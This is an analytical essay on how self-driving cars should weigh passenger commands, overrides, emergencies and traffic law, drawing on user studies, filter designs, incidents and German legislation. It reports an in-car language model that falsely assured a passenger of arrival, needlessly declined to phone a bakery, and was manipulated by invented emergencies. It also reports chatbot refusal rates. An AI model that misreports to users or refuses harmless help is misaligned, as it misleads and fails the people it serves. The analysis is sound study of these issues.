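The experiment made this outcome likely, because obeying the limit meant failing the task and nobody could crash into a real person or lose a real licence. The result does not show that 99% of late drivers will ignore their car. Still, only 39 of the 432 interventions were full takeovers. People mostly preferred to have the car speed for them, and manufacturers have to decide whether to accept that request.

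*Exploring Passenger-Automated Vehicle Negotiation Utilizing Large Language Models for Natural Interaction* (Stampf, Colley and colleagues, 2024) describes a third Ulm experiment, in which 14 people did the bakery errand in a car that would neither speed nor hand over control. When the car refused in silence, participants rated their frustration at 16.4 on a 21-point scale. When a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, asked about the urgency and explained the risks, they rated it at 10.0. Ten of the 14 still wanted to take over after that explanation, compared with 13 after the silent refusal.

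The conversations went in directions the researchers had not planned for. One participant tried to make the car go faster by declaring an emergency or claiming that the sign showed a higher limit. Five bargained for a few extra kilometres per hour or argued that speeding was fine because the street was empty. The model also made mistakes. It once falsely assured a passenger that the car would arrive on time. Having been told to play a driver, it twice declined to phone the bakery because calling while driving would be unsafe. In other drives somebody thought of phoning the bakery, which solved the passenger's problem without breaking any law. To refuse well, a car should probably keep to the speed limit and help with whatever the passenger was hurrying to do.

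### Filtering a spoken command

A car that accepts free-form speech must distinguish "I'm late" from "run the light". *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) tests one of the clearest published designs, Purdue University's Jev-AD, in simulated and replayed traffic. Jev-AD uses a model called Jev, which receives a description and a set of fixed questions and returns a probability for each possible answer, not text, in about 0.13 seconds.

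When the passenger speaks, the software puts four questions to the model in one go:

1. Does the command explicitly ask the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law?
2. Is it unrelated to driving?
3. How aggressive a style does it ask for, on a scale from "stop" to "as fast as possible"?
4. Which manoeuvre does it request: none, a stop, a lane change to the left or right, or letting another vehicle merge?

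The car's response depends mainly on the first answer, a probability p. If p is 0.8 or more, the car refuses. If p is at least 0.2 but below 0.8, it holds the command and should ask what the passenger means, although in the simulation it did not act. If p is below 0.2, the car accepts the command, unless the second answer gives a probability of 0.5 or more that the remark is unrelated to driving, in which case the car ignores it. The answers on style and manoeuvre then go to the driving step. The text of a refused command never reaches that step, so it cannot influence the driving.

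Qu and colleagues fixed these thresholds before testing the filter on 138 commands in English and Chinese. It blocked, meaning it either refused or held, all 23 unsafe commands, including tailgating and running a red light, and none of the 105 safe ones. The other ten were borderline, with no agreed right answer. The filter refused none of these but held 30%, including a request to stay glued to the bumper in front so that nobody could cut in. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna also blocked every unsafe command, but it blocked 4% of the safe ones too and took about ten times as long.

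A perfect score on 23 commands is encouraging, but the sample is small. A filter that missed one unsafe request in eight would have about a 5% chance of catching all 23, since (7/8)²³ ≈ 0.046. The researchers also wrote the commands themselves, whereas the Ulm participants made up their excuses on the spot.

The more serious limit is the word "explicitly", which makes the first question depend only on what the passenger said and not on the street. "Pull over here, please" contains no explicit request to break a law, so the filter would presumably allow it in the Ulm no-stopping zone. As a second safeguard, another model predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next two seconds for every available action, and Jev is instructed to avoid any action that leads to a collision or a near miss when a safe one exists. These predictions cut collisions in simulated motorway merging from 26.0%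 to 2.4% of the cars' runs. But this safeguard checks only for collisions and near misses, so it would not catch a car that stops illegally or exceeds the speed limit without causing either.

The request "I'm late for a meeting, please get me there quickly" gets through both safeguards. In the merging tests, cars given this request averaged 26.7 metres per second (about 96 km/h), compared with 19.2 (about 69 km/h) without a command. Whether the higher speed is acceptable depends on the speed limit, which neither safeguard checks. An engineer could add this check with a map and a hard constraint on speed. Qu and colleagues have not yet tried the system on a real vehicle.

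A general-purpose chatbot would be worse at blocking unsafe requests. *DriveSafe* (Kumar, Tapwal and Maple, 2026) gave six language models prompts covering 129 kinds of driving risk. The models refused between 19% and 58% of the prompts about technical risks. All six are old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Refusing is also not always the right response. If a driver asks whether they may overtake on the right when the left lane is blocked, a correct answer about local law would help them more than a refusal.

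### A car that ignores its passenger

Building a car that takes instructions from nobody may not avoid the problem. Some current research models come close to this by accident, and they are not especially safe.

*Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a passenger's words change what driving models do. If a passenger says "turn left" at a junction and the car turns left, it may have understood, or it may turn left there whatever anyone says. The researchers therefore ran each scene twice from an identical start, changing only the instruction. At this junction, the passenger would ask to turn left in one run and to go straight in the other, both of which are safe and legal. A model that always turns left follows half of the individual instructions but gets no pair fully right.

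They tested six vision-language-action models in the CARLA driving simulator on 64 such pairs, each in three wordings, for a total of 2,304 runs. Of the runs that succeeded, 93.2% had no successful partner, but this figure is easy to misread because few runs succeeded. The published rates imply 118 successful runs, of which 110 had no successful partner and the other eight made up four complete pairs. No model succeeded at both halves of a pair in all three wordings.

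Failing a pair does not prove that a model ignored the passenger's words, since it may have understood them and then driven badly. For more direct evidence, the researchers compared the paths that a model took under opposite instructions in scenes reconstructed from real roads. For Alpamayo 1.5, from NVIDIA, the typical distance between the two paths was 15 centimetres, so the instructions made almost no difference. The same model drove very well by the usual measures, with no collisions, no departures from the road and a score of 97 out of 100 for progress along the route.

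You et al. added six cases to examine dangerous requests from passengers. In two, the passenger asked the car to park in an occupied bay. In the other four, the passenger asked it to overtake at once when that was unsafe, follow less than a second behind the car in front, drive at 14 metres per second or more despite a lower limit, or cut in dangerously. Depending on the case, the right response was to refuse, fall back on a safe action, or carry out a restricted version of the request.

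Across the six models and six cases, the car carried out the prohibited manoeuvre in only 3 of 36 runs, but it passed the safety check in only 7. In at least 26 runs, then, it neither did what the passenger asked nor drove safely. Three runs counted as fully correct, all of them refusals, and none of the 24 attempts at a fallback or a restricted alternative succeeded. Six cases, two for each kind of response, are too few to rank the models or predict how often a car on the road would fail. But the results do show that a car can disobey an unsafe request and still drive unsafely. For example, a car that ignores a request to tailgate keeps whatever following distance it would have chosen anyway, which may be unsafe.

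A car that ignores its passenger's requests in order to block dangerous ones will also ignore useful ones. Passengers sometimes notice what the sensors have missed, or need to get out. ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) describes how Elliot Slade's robotaxi reached roadworks on Highway 101 near San Francisco. "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away," according to the report, and police followed the car. Slade's judgement was better than the software's at that moment, and a rider in that situation needs a command that the car will follow.

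### Speed profiles and the driver's foot

Tesla's Full Self-Driving lets the driver choose how fast and how assertively the car drives, through profiles such as "Chill" and "Hurry". In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max", which, according to the release notes, drives faster and changes lanes more often than "Hurry". NHTSA, which was already investigating how the software handled traffic law, asked Tesla for information about the profile that month and said that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying the law.

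That is legally simple, and it works as long as a licensed person is watching the road, but it is an odd way to allocate decisions. When the Ulm car asked "Should I stop here anyway?", the user approved a particular offence at a particular place, whereas someone who picks a fast profile in the driveway approves a general driving style. The manufacturer decides what that style means at the next school or roadworks, and the driver finds out when the car does it. A command filter such as Jev-AD's does not apply, because there is no spoken command to check.

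The best argument for profiles is that they discourage impatient drivers from overriding the car. A driver who finds the car too timid can press the accelerator or switch the system off, and the Ulm results suggest that many would. A slightly brisk profile that keeps the software's braking and lane-keeping might be safer than an impatient human. This is plausible for a profile that changes lanes more readily within the speed limit, but much less convincing for one that routinely exceeds it, because people who would never have pressed the pedal themselves would then speed by default. A manufacturer could keep the benefit by letting the profiles vary everything except compliance with the law.

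A supervised car still has to allow physical override, since the human is there to correct the software, but this also lets the human defeat the software. Campbell (2026) reports in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that US National Transportation Safety Board investigators confirmed in July 2026 that a Tesla driver had overridden Full Self-Driving in a fatal crash. NHTSA was also investigating. An override like this matters for blame because it puts a human decision between the software and the outcome. It is weak evidence of whether overrides do more good than harm overall, because a crash after an override leads to an investigation, while a driver who brakes in time for something the car missed usually leaves no public record.

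### Speeding to hospital

Suppose a passenger's father has collapsed in the back seat and the passenger wants the car to get to a hospital as fast as it can.

The car can do much to help without breaking the law. It can drop its planned stops, take the quickest route to the nearest emergency department and call ahead. Yu describes an agentic vehicle that does some of this unprompted. The car should also call an ambulance at once, because a crew that meets it on the way may be able to start treatment before the car could reach any hospital.

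Speeding saves less time than people in a panic are likely to assume. Eight kilometres take 9.6 minutes at a steady 50 km/h and 6.9 minutes at 70. In a city the saving would usually be less than 2.7 minutes, because traffic and junctions delay the car at either speed. Two minutes could still matter a great deal for some medical conditions, so the small saving does not settle whether the car should speed. The car should weigh a modest gain for one person against a higher risk to everyone else on the route, who have no siren to warn them of the emergency as they would with an ambulance.

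The result here depends on the kind of control. Jev-AD's filter would probably refuse "go through the red light, he's dying", because it explicitly requests an offence. It would probably accept "please hurry, he's dying" and drive faster, so the more candid passenger would get less help. A fast profile adds the same speed whether someone is dying or late for the cinema. With a wheel and pedals, the passenger could take over and answer for it later. But a terrified son or daughter would be poorly suited to this, since the Ulm researchers note that people who take over suddenly tend to steer less steadily and know less about the traffic around them.

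The software cannot easily check whether a claimed emergency is real. At Ulm, somebody invented one for the sake of a cake, and if claiming an emergency let the car go faster, people would quickly learn to claim one. A remote employee might be able to check by talking to the passenger and perhaps looking through a cabin camera. The car's response could then depend on how well the claim has been checked. On the passenger's word alone, the car would change its destination and call for help, which does little harm if the claim is false. Going beyond the law would require at least a human who has checked the claim and a legal system that excuses the offence, which is a separate question.

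### Driving away from an attacker

The case is harder when someone threatens the passengers. In January 2026 a man attacked a Waymo in San Francisco with passengers inside. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) gives the account of one passenger, Fulop. The man tried the doors, which were locked, and threatened to kill the people inside. The passengers phoned the emergency number and Waymo's support line. Waymo told them it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. The software does not let riders climb into the driver's seat and take over. After about six minutes, bystanders who were cheering the man on distracted him, and the car drove off once he had moved far enough away.

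The AI Incident Database (2026) lists another such episode from 9 May, in which vandals smashed a Waymo in the city's Marina District with a rider trapped inside. KQED reported an earlier case in which two men blocked a woman's car at a red light and demanded her phone number, and the car remained stalled after they moved away. Waymo, which was then giving about 100,000 rides a week, called such situations "exceedingly rare".

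In all these cases the attackers exploited the rule that a driverless car should not move towards a person. That rule is right nearly all the time, but it lets anyone who stands close enough hold the car in place. A human driver in Fulop's position might have edged forward or reversed, and many people would not blame them, even if it put the attacker at some risk.

There are good reasons not to give the car the same freedom. Its software would have to tell an attacker from a protester, a drunk or a police officer ordering it to stay put, and the shooting in Austin showed how badly robotaxis could misread people in the road. A passenger could also use the car as a weapon, making it push through a crowd by claiming to feel threatened. Six minutes behind locked doors is frightening, but in this case the doors held, and a car that knocked somebody down could have killed them.

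That argument supports a ban on driving into people, but not a ban on moving whenever anybody is nearby, which is closer to what Waymo's staff told Fulop. Often there will be a clear way out behind the car or to one side, and a remote employee who can see through the cameras could authorise a slow move in that direction with the collision limits still in force. If attackers have completely surrounded the car, the choice is between waiting for the police and risking somebody's life, and waiting seems right unless the attackers are about to get in. Fulop told The New York Times that he would avoid the service at night unless Waymo changed its policy of not intervening.

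Waymo intervenes when its own riders are the danger. In July 2026 it stopped a car in San Mateo and called the police because two teenagers were shooting gel beads out of the window (Ars Technica, *Two teens learn the hard way not to do toy gun drive-bys*, 2026). In September it called the police on two passengers who were handling an assault rifle (Landymore, *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*, 2026). The company will stop a car to overrule its riders but will not move one to rescue a threatened rider. The main difference is that moving a car close to a person endangers more bystanders than stopping it.

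A vehicle can respond to some threats to its passenger without breaking any rule. In 2024 several young men in a car followed a woman's robotaxi at night, honking and shouting at her. Anchorage Daily News' *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* (2024) reports that she was afraid of leading them to her home and did not know how to change the route. She could lawfully have asked for a new destination, but the controls did not make it clear how. A clearly marked button that sends the car to a police station or another busy, well-lit place would have helped.

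### Who should hold the override

The main reason to let users override the car is that its software makes mistakes. Slade's car drove into roadworks, and a rider who can order a stop does not have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the fault. People also have information that the car lacks, such as who is in the vehicle behind. Many also want control for its own sake. In the Ulm negotiation study, most participants wanted to take over even when they liked the car's explanations. If people refuse to ride without that control, they lose any safety benefit the car offers.

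However, the same people used control to break the law almost whenever a study gave them the chance and a reason. As with a close pass, people outside the car share the risk. Supervision offers less protection than it seems to, because a person who has not been driving is poorly prepared to take over. In a robotaxi, the rider may be drunk, asleep, unlicensed or a child, so a steering wheel would be a hazard.

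Much of this disagreement goes away if designers separate overrides that endanger other people from those that don't. A rider who tells the car to slow down, leave more room, take another route or pull over at the next safe place is usually not adding risk for anyone else, and the car should obey without asking for a reason. Exceeding the speed limit, passing closer or crossing a solid line puts others at risk, so a driverless car should refuse such requests and offer some practical help. The Ulm parking results suggest that such refusals need not reduce trust much, at least when little is at stake. In a supervised car, the driver still controls the pedals, so the manufacturer decides only whether its own software will speed when asked.

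Even cautious commands such as "stop" need limits. Stopping immediately in a fast lane can cause a crash, and blocking an ambulance can delay it long enough for someone to die, so the car should treat "stop" as a command to stop at the nearest safe place. If an attacker is at the window, stopping is more dangerous for the rider than driving away.

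## Whether a vehicle should ever break traffic law

A car that will not cross a solid line for an impatient passenger may still need to cross one to get around a van that will block the lane for hours, or to avoid a child who has run out from the pavement. Several of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed would have crossed just to get past a slow cyclist. Whether any of these crossings breaks the law depends on the reason and the country, and "breaking the law" is used to mean four different things.

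### Four kinds of law-breaking

Traffic law often contains exceptions, so a driver can sometimes go through a red light legally. In Germany, an ambulance driver on an emergency run may do so. According to Polizei Dein Partner (2025), a German police prevention portal, safety still takes priority over speed, and the driver must take more care the further they depart from the normal rules. An ordinary driver may also go through a red light when a police officer waves them on.

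Necessity is a legal defence that excuses someone for breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm, as when a driver swerves over the line to miss a child. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reviews attempts to program the same principle into vehicles, so that they choose the lesser violation when no lawful action exists. Nobody has written down exactly when necessity applies, so a court may have to decide afterwards.

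The answer is less clear for violations that are common and tolerated. Many drivers do 52 in a 50 km/h zone and the police rarely stop them, but it is still an offence. Manas and colleagues describe work by McLachlan and colleagues that included a 5% speed tolerance to match real enforcement. Waymo's shift towards more assertive driving raises the same issue.

A vehicle that breaks traffic law commits a violation, even by mistake, unless an exception or emergency excuses it. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes complaints from members of the public about driverless cars. One person reported that a Cruise robotaxi ran a stop sign, and another that a car went round a fire engine and parked in a bus stop. These complaints are unverified, and software mistakes probably explain most such incidents.

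Crossing a solid line can fall into any of four categories. It is lawful where the code lets drivers cross to pass a very slow cyclist, and necessity may excuse it when a child is in the way. It is customary on a street where everybody crosses the line to pass bicycles, and it is a plain violation if the car crosses only because its passenger is late. An argument for one category does not carry over to the others, so the case for swerving around a child does not justify driving at 52 in a 50 zone.

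### The argument for strict obedience

Regulators tend to start by requiring strict obedience. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires an active system to follow the traffic rules of the country it is driving in, and Britain has drafted its own principle on obeying traffic law.

One reason for a vehicle to obey traffic law is that the law settles disputes between people who never negotiate with each other. A late passenger and a cyclist want different things from the same piece of road, and a public authority that answers to both has already decided how they should share it. A manufacturer that programs its own exception overrules that decision, probably in favour of its customer. If a car should follow terms that everybody could accept, there is reason to start with the law, because it is the closest thing to such terms that already exists.

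Fleet size is another reason for caution, because an exception that looks harmless in one car can cause a predictable number of serious crashes when thousands of cars follow it. Suppose 3,000 robotaxis run the same software, and twice a day each comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid center line. If they cross the line to pass every time, the fleet makes about 2.2 million crossings a year. Suppose also that one crossing in a million ends in a serious crash. A single driver with the same habit could expect one crash in about 1,370 years and would reasonably ignore the risk, but the fleet's operator could expect about two a year.

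The remaining reason is accountability. Society is lenient with human drivers partly because they have something to lose. A driver who crosses the centre line can explain themselves to a police officer, may lose their licence, and shares the danger of a head-on crash. Software has no licence to lose and cannot fear a crash, so the usual grounds for trusting a driver's judgement are missing.

### Where strict obedience runs into trouble

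The argument about public settlement depends on the law giving one answer, but traffic rules sometimes conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light, one rule requires the car to make way and another requires it to stay behind the stop line. A driverless vehicle may also be unable to follow some rules. Sohjoa Baltic's *Joint Legal Implementation Roadmap* (2018), written for a project on automated buses, concluded that such vehicles could not avoid violating some provisions of Germany's road traffic regulations.

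Researchers usually deal with contradictions by ranking the rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes work on overtaking in Queensland, Australia, that used defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions in which a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. Rulebooks apply a priority order to driving more generally. Sometimes the law supplies the ranking, as when an officer overrides a traffic light. Otherwise an engineer has to choose the ranking, which then lacks the public authority that made obedience attractive. The settlement argument therefore supports obeying the law as a whole, with its exceptions and defences, rather than applying each rule in isolation.

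Rigid compliance can also block traffic. Manas and colleagues describe a car at a four-way stop that never nudges forward. Human drivers expect some assertiveness, so the car might wait forever, yet creeping into the junction too early is sometimes technically a violation. They also warn that aggressive drivers could exploit an overly strict car. A fleet would repeat this hesitation at thousands of junctions, just as it would repeat an illegal crossing. The argument from scale therefore applies to dangerous obedience as much as to dangerous exceptions, and it supports making such choices in advance and in public.

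The case for tolerated speeding is much weaker. On an eight-kilometre trip at 50 km/h, a 5% tolerance saves 27 seconds at most. It also makes the braking distance about 10% longer, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Defenders would reply that a car should match the traffic around it, which matters on a motorway where everyone else is going faster. But a large fleet also influences how fast that traffic moves. When its cars keep to the limit, the drivers behind them often have to do the same, which changes what counts as normal on that street. Fleet cars that drive slightly over the limit to match other drivers help keep speeding normal.

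A car that strictly obeys traffic law will drive through a red light when a police officer waves it on, because the law puts the officer above the signal. The robotaxis in Austin that sat still while police waved them on were therefore not being strictly obedient. The officer is also a person who can answer for the decision, which resolves the worry about accountability.

The practical difficulty is knowing whose directions to obey. A car may have to distinguish an officer from a construction worker with authority over one lane, and both from a bystander in a bright jacket. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that manufacturers should have to identify when ordinary rules may conflict with such directions, then demonstrate what the vehicle does in each case. NHTSA announced in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated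 vehicles, and Tsipursky wants the tests to include these situations.

An operator can still be held accountable when software chooses to break a traffic law. The software has no licence to lose, but the operator can be fined or lose its permit. The car can also record which rule it broke and why, and that record may be more reliable than a human driver's explanation a week later. The record helps only if someone outside the company can see it and penalise the operator when the reason was bad.

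Strict obedience is fairly defensible as long as it means obeying the whole law. It rules out plain violations, and it should also rule out customary speeding, at least until a legislature decides otherwise. Necessity can still justify breaking a rule, but only when someone's safety is at stake and no lawful option would protect them, so avoiding a delay is not enough.

### How to write a rule for a machine

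A car can obey the whole law only if its software contains the whole law in a usable form. Researchers often write traffic rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what is true over time. The rule against crossing a solid line can be very short:

□(solid ⇒ ¬cross)

Here "solid" is true when the line beside the car is solid, and "cross" is true when any part of the car is over it. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and the box □ means "at every moment". The whole formula means that whenever the line is solid, the car is not crossing it. If the software checks ten times a second, a three-second crossing breaks the rule at thirty successive checks, though a single violation is enough to make the formula false. The notation also has symbols for "next", "eventually" and "until", which are useful for rules about the order of events, such as waiting behind the stop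 line until the light turns green.

A planner can use the same formula to reject paths before the car drives them, and a separate monitor can use it to check what the car did.

Now suppose a van has stalled in the lane. Manas and colleagues describe a framework by Manas and Paschke that adds a layer of exceptions above each base rule, with this very case as the example: the car may cross a solid line to get round a stalled vehicle "if done with caution". *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), which covers German rules, instead divides each rule into a premise and a conclusion and puts exceptions in the premise. Written that way, the rule becomes:

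□((solid ∧ ¬(stalled ∧ caution)) ⇒ ¬cross)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The car may cross a solid line only if there is a stalled vehicle ahead and the car is acting with caution. A single formula like this is true when the car passes the stalled vehicle properly. Manas and Paschke's layers keep more information, because a monitor can record that the car broke the base rule against crossing and that an exception justified it.

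The logic is now exact, but its terms are imprecise. A van with its hazard lights on may have broken down, or its driver may be delivering a parcel and about to return. A bus at a stop is stationary but not stalled. The cyclist is moving, however slowly, so this exception does not help the late passenger.

"With caution" is harder still. An engineer might begin with the distance the car can see ahead. Suppose passing the van means travelling 30 metres in the opposite lane. At 20 km/h that takes 5.4 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres. Adding the car's own 30 metres and a two-second margin of about 28 metres, it needs a clear view of roughly 133 metres before it starts. At 10 km/h, it spends twice as long in the wrong lane and needs about 208 metres. Most people would say that a cautious driver goes slowly and gets back into lane quickly, but here the car can't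 do both, and the engineer has to settle on one number for the formula.

Signal temporal logic, a relative of the notation above, can at least measure how far a car is above or below such a number. If the required view is 133 metres, a car that can see 150 metres satisfies the condition by 17 metres, and one that can see 120 metres fails it by 13. *LawBreaker* (2022) expressed Chinese traffic laws in this logic, then automatically generated driving scenarios to find different ways of violating them. Its tests made Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, break 14 laws in simulation, and 173 of the generated scenarios ended in accidents. That version of Apollo is old now, but the method still shows that formal rules let software check more simulated runs than lawyers could watch.

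### Who fills in the vague words

Choosing the numbers is a normal part of formalising traffic law. *Road Traffic Law Adaptive Decision-making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022) treats it as a separate step, after analysing a law's logic and writing the formula. Sometimes researchers postpone it. *From Specifications to Behavior* (2019) formalises a rule from the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, that bans overtaking on the right except in congested traffic. The paper could not define congestion because its model did not include vehicle speeds. It suggests that traffic could count as congested whenever all the other vehicles are slower than some threshold, which would still have to be chosen.

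Courts have already settled some of these questions. Maierhofer and colleagues (reviewed by Manas and colleagues) worked with legal experts to define the "sufficient distance" that German law requires between vehicles. They drew on court rulings and a German rule of thumb, which is to leave half the speedometer reading in metres. At 100 km/h that means 50 metres, or 1.8 seconds of travel.

Yu and colleagues, in another study covered by the survey, statistically analysed hundreds of human lane changes to decide how far a car has to move sideways before it interferes with others. Manas and colleagues compare this to how courts judge what is reasonable. The comparison is only partly fair, because a court can decide that a common practice is careless, whereas a standard based on average human driving permits whatever is common. If most drivers pass cyclists too closely, a threshold taken from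 their behaviour will permit the same thing, and a tolerated custom that no one voted for will become part of the car's version of the law.

Court rulings carry more authority, but they may be hard to turn into a number. Under the German standard, for example, an ambulance driver crossing a junction on red must edge in cautiously until satisfied that all the cross traffic has noticed the ambulance's signals. A self-driving car would have to estimate what other drivers have noticed. It would also need a sliding scale for caution rather than a fixed threshold, because the required care increases with the departure from the rules.

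A language model could read the law directly and avoid some of this translation. Manas and colleagues describe a system that retrieves the relevant regulation and has a language model advise the planner, for example to stop for a school bus with flashing lights. They worry that such models may invent rules or misread exceptions, and that nobody can yet verify them formally. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect reading of "with caution" would not give the planner a distance. The survey treats it as safer for legal experts to write the rules in a restricted form of English, which software converts into logic predictably. Someone would still have to choose the distance, but it would be a legal expert, and others could read the choice.

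Manas and colleagues note that most research covers only part of traffic law, such as motorway driving or basic signals, and that encoding even one country's full code and keeping it up to date would be daunting. A car will therefore meet situations in which its encoded rules permit no way forward, whether or not the law itself would permit one.

### Germany's answer is to stop and ask

Germany legislated for this situation in 2021. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2021), added sections 1d to 1l to the Road Traffic Act, and a committee revised it in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (Bundestag, 2021). Section 1e sets the technical requirements for driverless vehicles. According to the Library of Congress (2021), a vehicle must be able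 to comply with traffic regulations independently, and must put itself into a minimal risk condition if it could continue only by breaking road traffic law.

Suppose a driverless taxi in Germany comes up behind the stalled van and finds no lawful way past. It stops in the safest place it can and turns on its hazard lights. It then proposes manoeuvres to a technical supervisor and sends data about the scene. The supervisor must be an individual human, who may look after several vehicles and need not watch them continuously. The supervisor assesses the proposals and must approve a manoeuvre if the data are good enough to judge it and it would not endanger traffic safety. The vehicle then carries out the manoeuvre itself.

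The vehicle must also refuse any manoeuvre specified by the supervisor that would endanger anybody, and go into the minimal risk condition instead. Passengers can trigger an emergency stop, but the vehicle still chooses a safe place. The committee added this power after discussions with consumer advocates. The supervisor must contact the passengers at once whenever the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

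This procedure answers much of the argument for strict obedience, because a person in a specified role makes each exception and the software never decides on its own that a rule doesn't matter. A passenger's hurry is not grounds for an exception. A slow cyclist normally isn't either, because the car can lawfully continue behind the bicycle.

Section 1e of the Act lets the supervisor release a manoeuvre precisely when the vehicle could otherwise continue only by breaking the law, but it does not specify whether the release makes the manoeuvre lawful. Often the question will not arise, because the supervisor will recognise an exception that the software missed. When there is no exception, the supervisor's judgement that the manoeuvre is safe seems to serve the same purpose as a necessity defence.

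The bill originally required equipment that could "comply with" the traffic rules addressed to drivers. The committee changed this to "correspond to" them, explaining that the vehicle's conduct must be equivalent in effect. The change probably helps with rules written for a driver with a human body, and it gives engineers a little more leeway than strict wording would.

Many of the conflicts never reach the supervisor because the vehicles may drive only in approved areas. The Bundestag bill's explanatory notes exclude places where a vehicle cannot follow the rules, and they mention level crossings without barriers and roads next to farm and forest tracks. This is a sensible way to avoid violations, but it may limit the vehicles' use in thinly populated rural areas, where such crossings and tracks are likely to be found. The same notes say that autonomous driving will make a decisive contribution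 to mobility in those areas.

### Protecting life and ignoring personal traits

When a child runs into the road, a car has no time to stop and ask. For such emergencies, section 1e requires an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must weigh their importance and rank human life highest. A car should therefore hit a parked car rather than a person. It would be strange if the system could not also cross a painted line to avoid the person, although the section does not cover this explicitly.

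If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The bill's notes give age, sex, and physical or mental condition as examples. The rule follows the recommendations of a federal ethics commission and is based on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life. The government decided not to list particular dilemmas because any list would have gaps.

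Section 1e leaves some of the famous questions open. It has no rule about the number of people on each side, which is not obviously a personal characteristic. It also ranks life above property but does not rank a cyclist's fear against ten minutes of a passenger's time, which is a far more common conflict.

### What a stopped car costs

A stop is safe for the car's legal record but not always for the street. Suppose the taxi behind the van blocks a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, and nobody else can get round. If the supervisor takes five minutes to release it, 50 vehicles will be waiting. Once traffic moves, the lane can discharge 1,800 vehicles an hour, so the queue takes another two and a half minutes to clear. The total delay is

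D = ½ · q · T² · s / (s − q)

where q is the number of vehicles arriving per minute, T is how long the blockage lasts, and s is the number that can leave per minute. With q = 10, T = 5 and s = 30, the drivers together lose 187.5 minutes, or about three hours. If the release takes ten minutes instead of five, they lose twelve and a half hours. Doubling the supervisor's response time quadruples the delay, and an ambulance in the queue would make minutes matter for another reason.

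An operator can reduce these delays by hiring more supervisors or by having each of them decide faster. Faster decisions are cheaper, but a supervisor with a dozen stopped cars waiting may start to approve whatever the software proposes. The software would then, in effect, be deciding when to cross solid lines. Tsipursky argues that a remote helper's powers should have defined limits, with a log of what the helper authorises and a quick way to withdraw the authority if something goes wrong.

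A lost connection is worse because it also cuts off the supervisor, who could have released the vehicle. Section 1e requires the vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if its radio link to the supervisor fails. A network failure could therefore strand many cars at once until the link returns or staff arrive.

Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, objects to a related duty to remove a vehicle in a minimal risk condition from the road without delay. Bitkom wants this duty interpreted in a workable way, in line with the rules for conventional vehicles. Its members have an obvious interest in this, but the comparison is reasonable for an occasional breakdown. It is less convincing when a car stops because its software could not find a lawful path, since the same software may stop the car again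 at the same van an hour later.

Better formal rules would prevent some of these stops, because a car programmed with the exception for stalled vehicles would not need a supervisor to release the manoeuvre. Records of past releases could help legislators address the rest. The German Act requires a vehicle's registered keeper to store the number and times of released manoeuvres, and to give them to the federal motor transport authority when it needs them for its work. If supervisors release the same crossing at the same kind of obstacle thousands of times without trouble, the legislature has good grounds to write an exception into the traffic code, but it has grounds to stop the releases if they lead to near misses.

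## How trade-offs between safety, law and passenger wishes are encoded

Software can check a path against a traffic law written as a formula and detect that it crosses a solid line, but the formula doesn't specify how much the crossing matters compared with a cyclist's safety or a passenger's lateness. The planner needs a way to make that comparison before it can choose a path, and engineers have several. Two cars with identical sensors can behave differently behind the same cyclist because their makers chose different methods.

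As an example with invented numbers, suppose the engineers want a gap of at least 1.5 metres whenever the car passes a cyclist, and the software predicts the following for its three options.

| Option | Risk of serious injury (per million manoeuvres) | Gap when passing | Delay | Time over the solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | no pass | 3 min | 0 s |
| Squeeze past | 4 | 1.0 m | 0 min | 0 s |
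| Cross the line | 3 | 1.8 m | 0.5 min | 3 s |

The risk column covers everyone involved. Crossing takes half a minute longer than squeezing past because the car first has to wait for oncoming traffic to clear.

### Weighted cost

For the cyclist case, the planner's weighted cost is:

J = w_r·r + w_g·g + w_l·l + w_d·d

Here r is the injury risk from the table, g is how far the gap falls short of 1.5 metres, in metres, l is the time over the line in seconds, and d is the delay in minutes. If the weights are 1 for risk, 10 for the gap and 5 for the line, the choice depends on w_d, the weight on delay.

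| Option | Cost when w_d = 2 | Cost when w_d = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Squeeze past | 4 + 5 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Cross the line | 3 + 15 + 1 = 19 | 3 + 15 + 2 = 20 |

On the same road with the same cyclist, the car waits at a weight of 2 and squeezes past at a weight of 4. The switch comes at about 2.7. On a longer road, the car squeezes past even at a weight of 2 if waiting would take more than four minutes.

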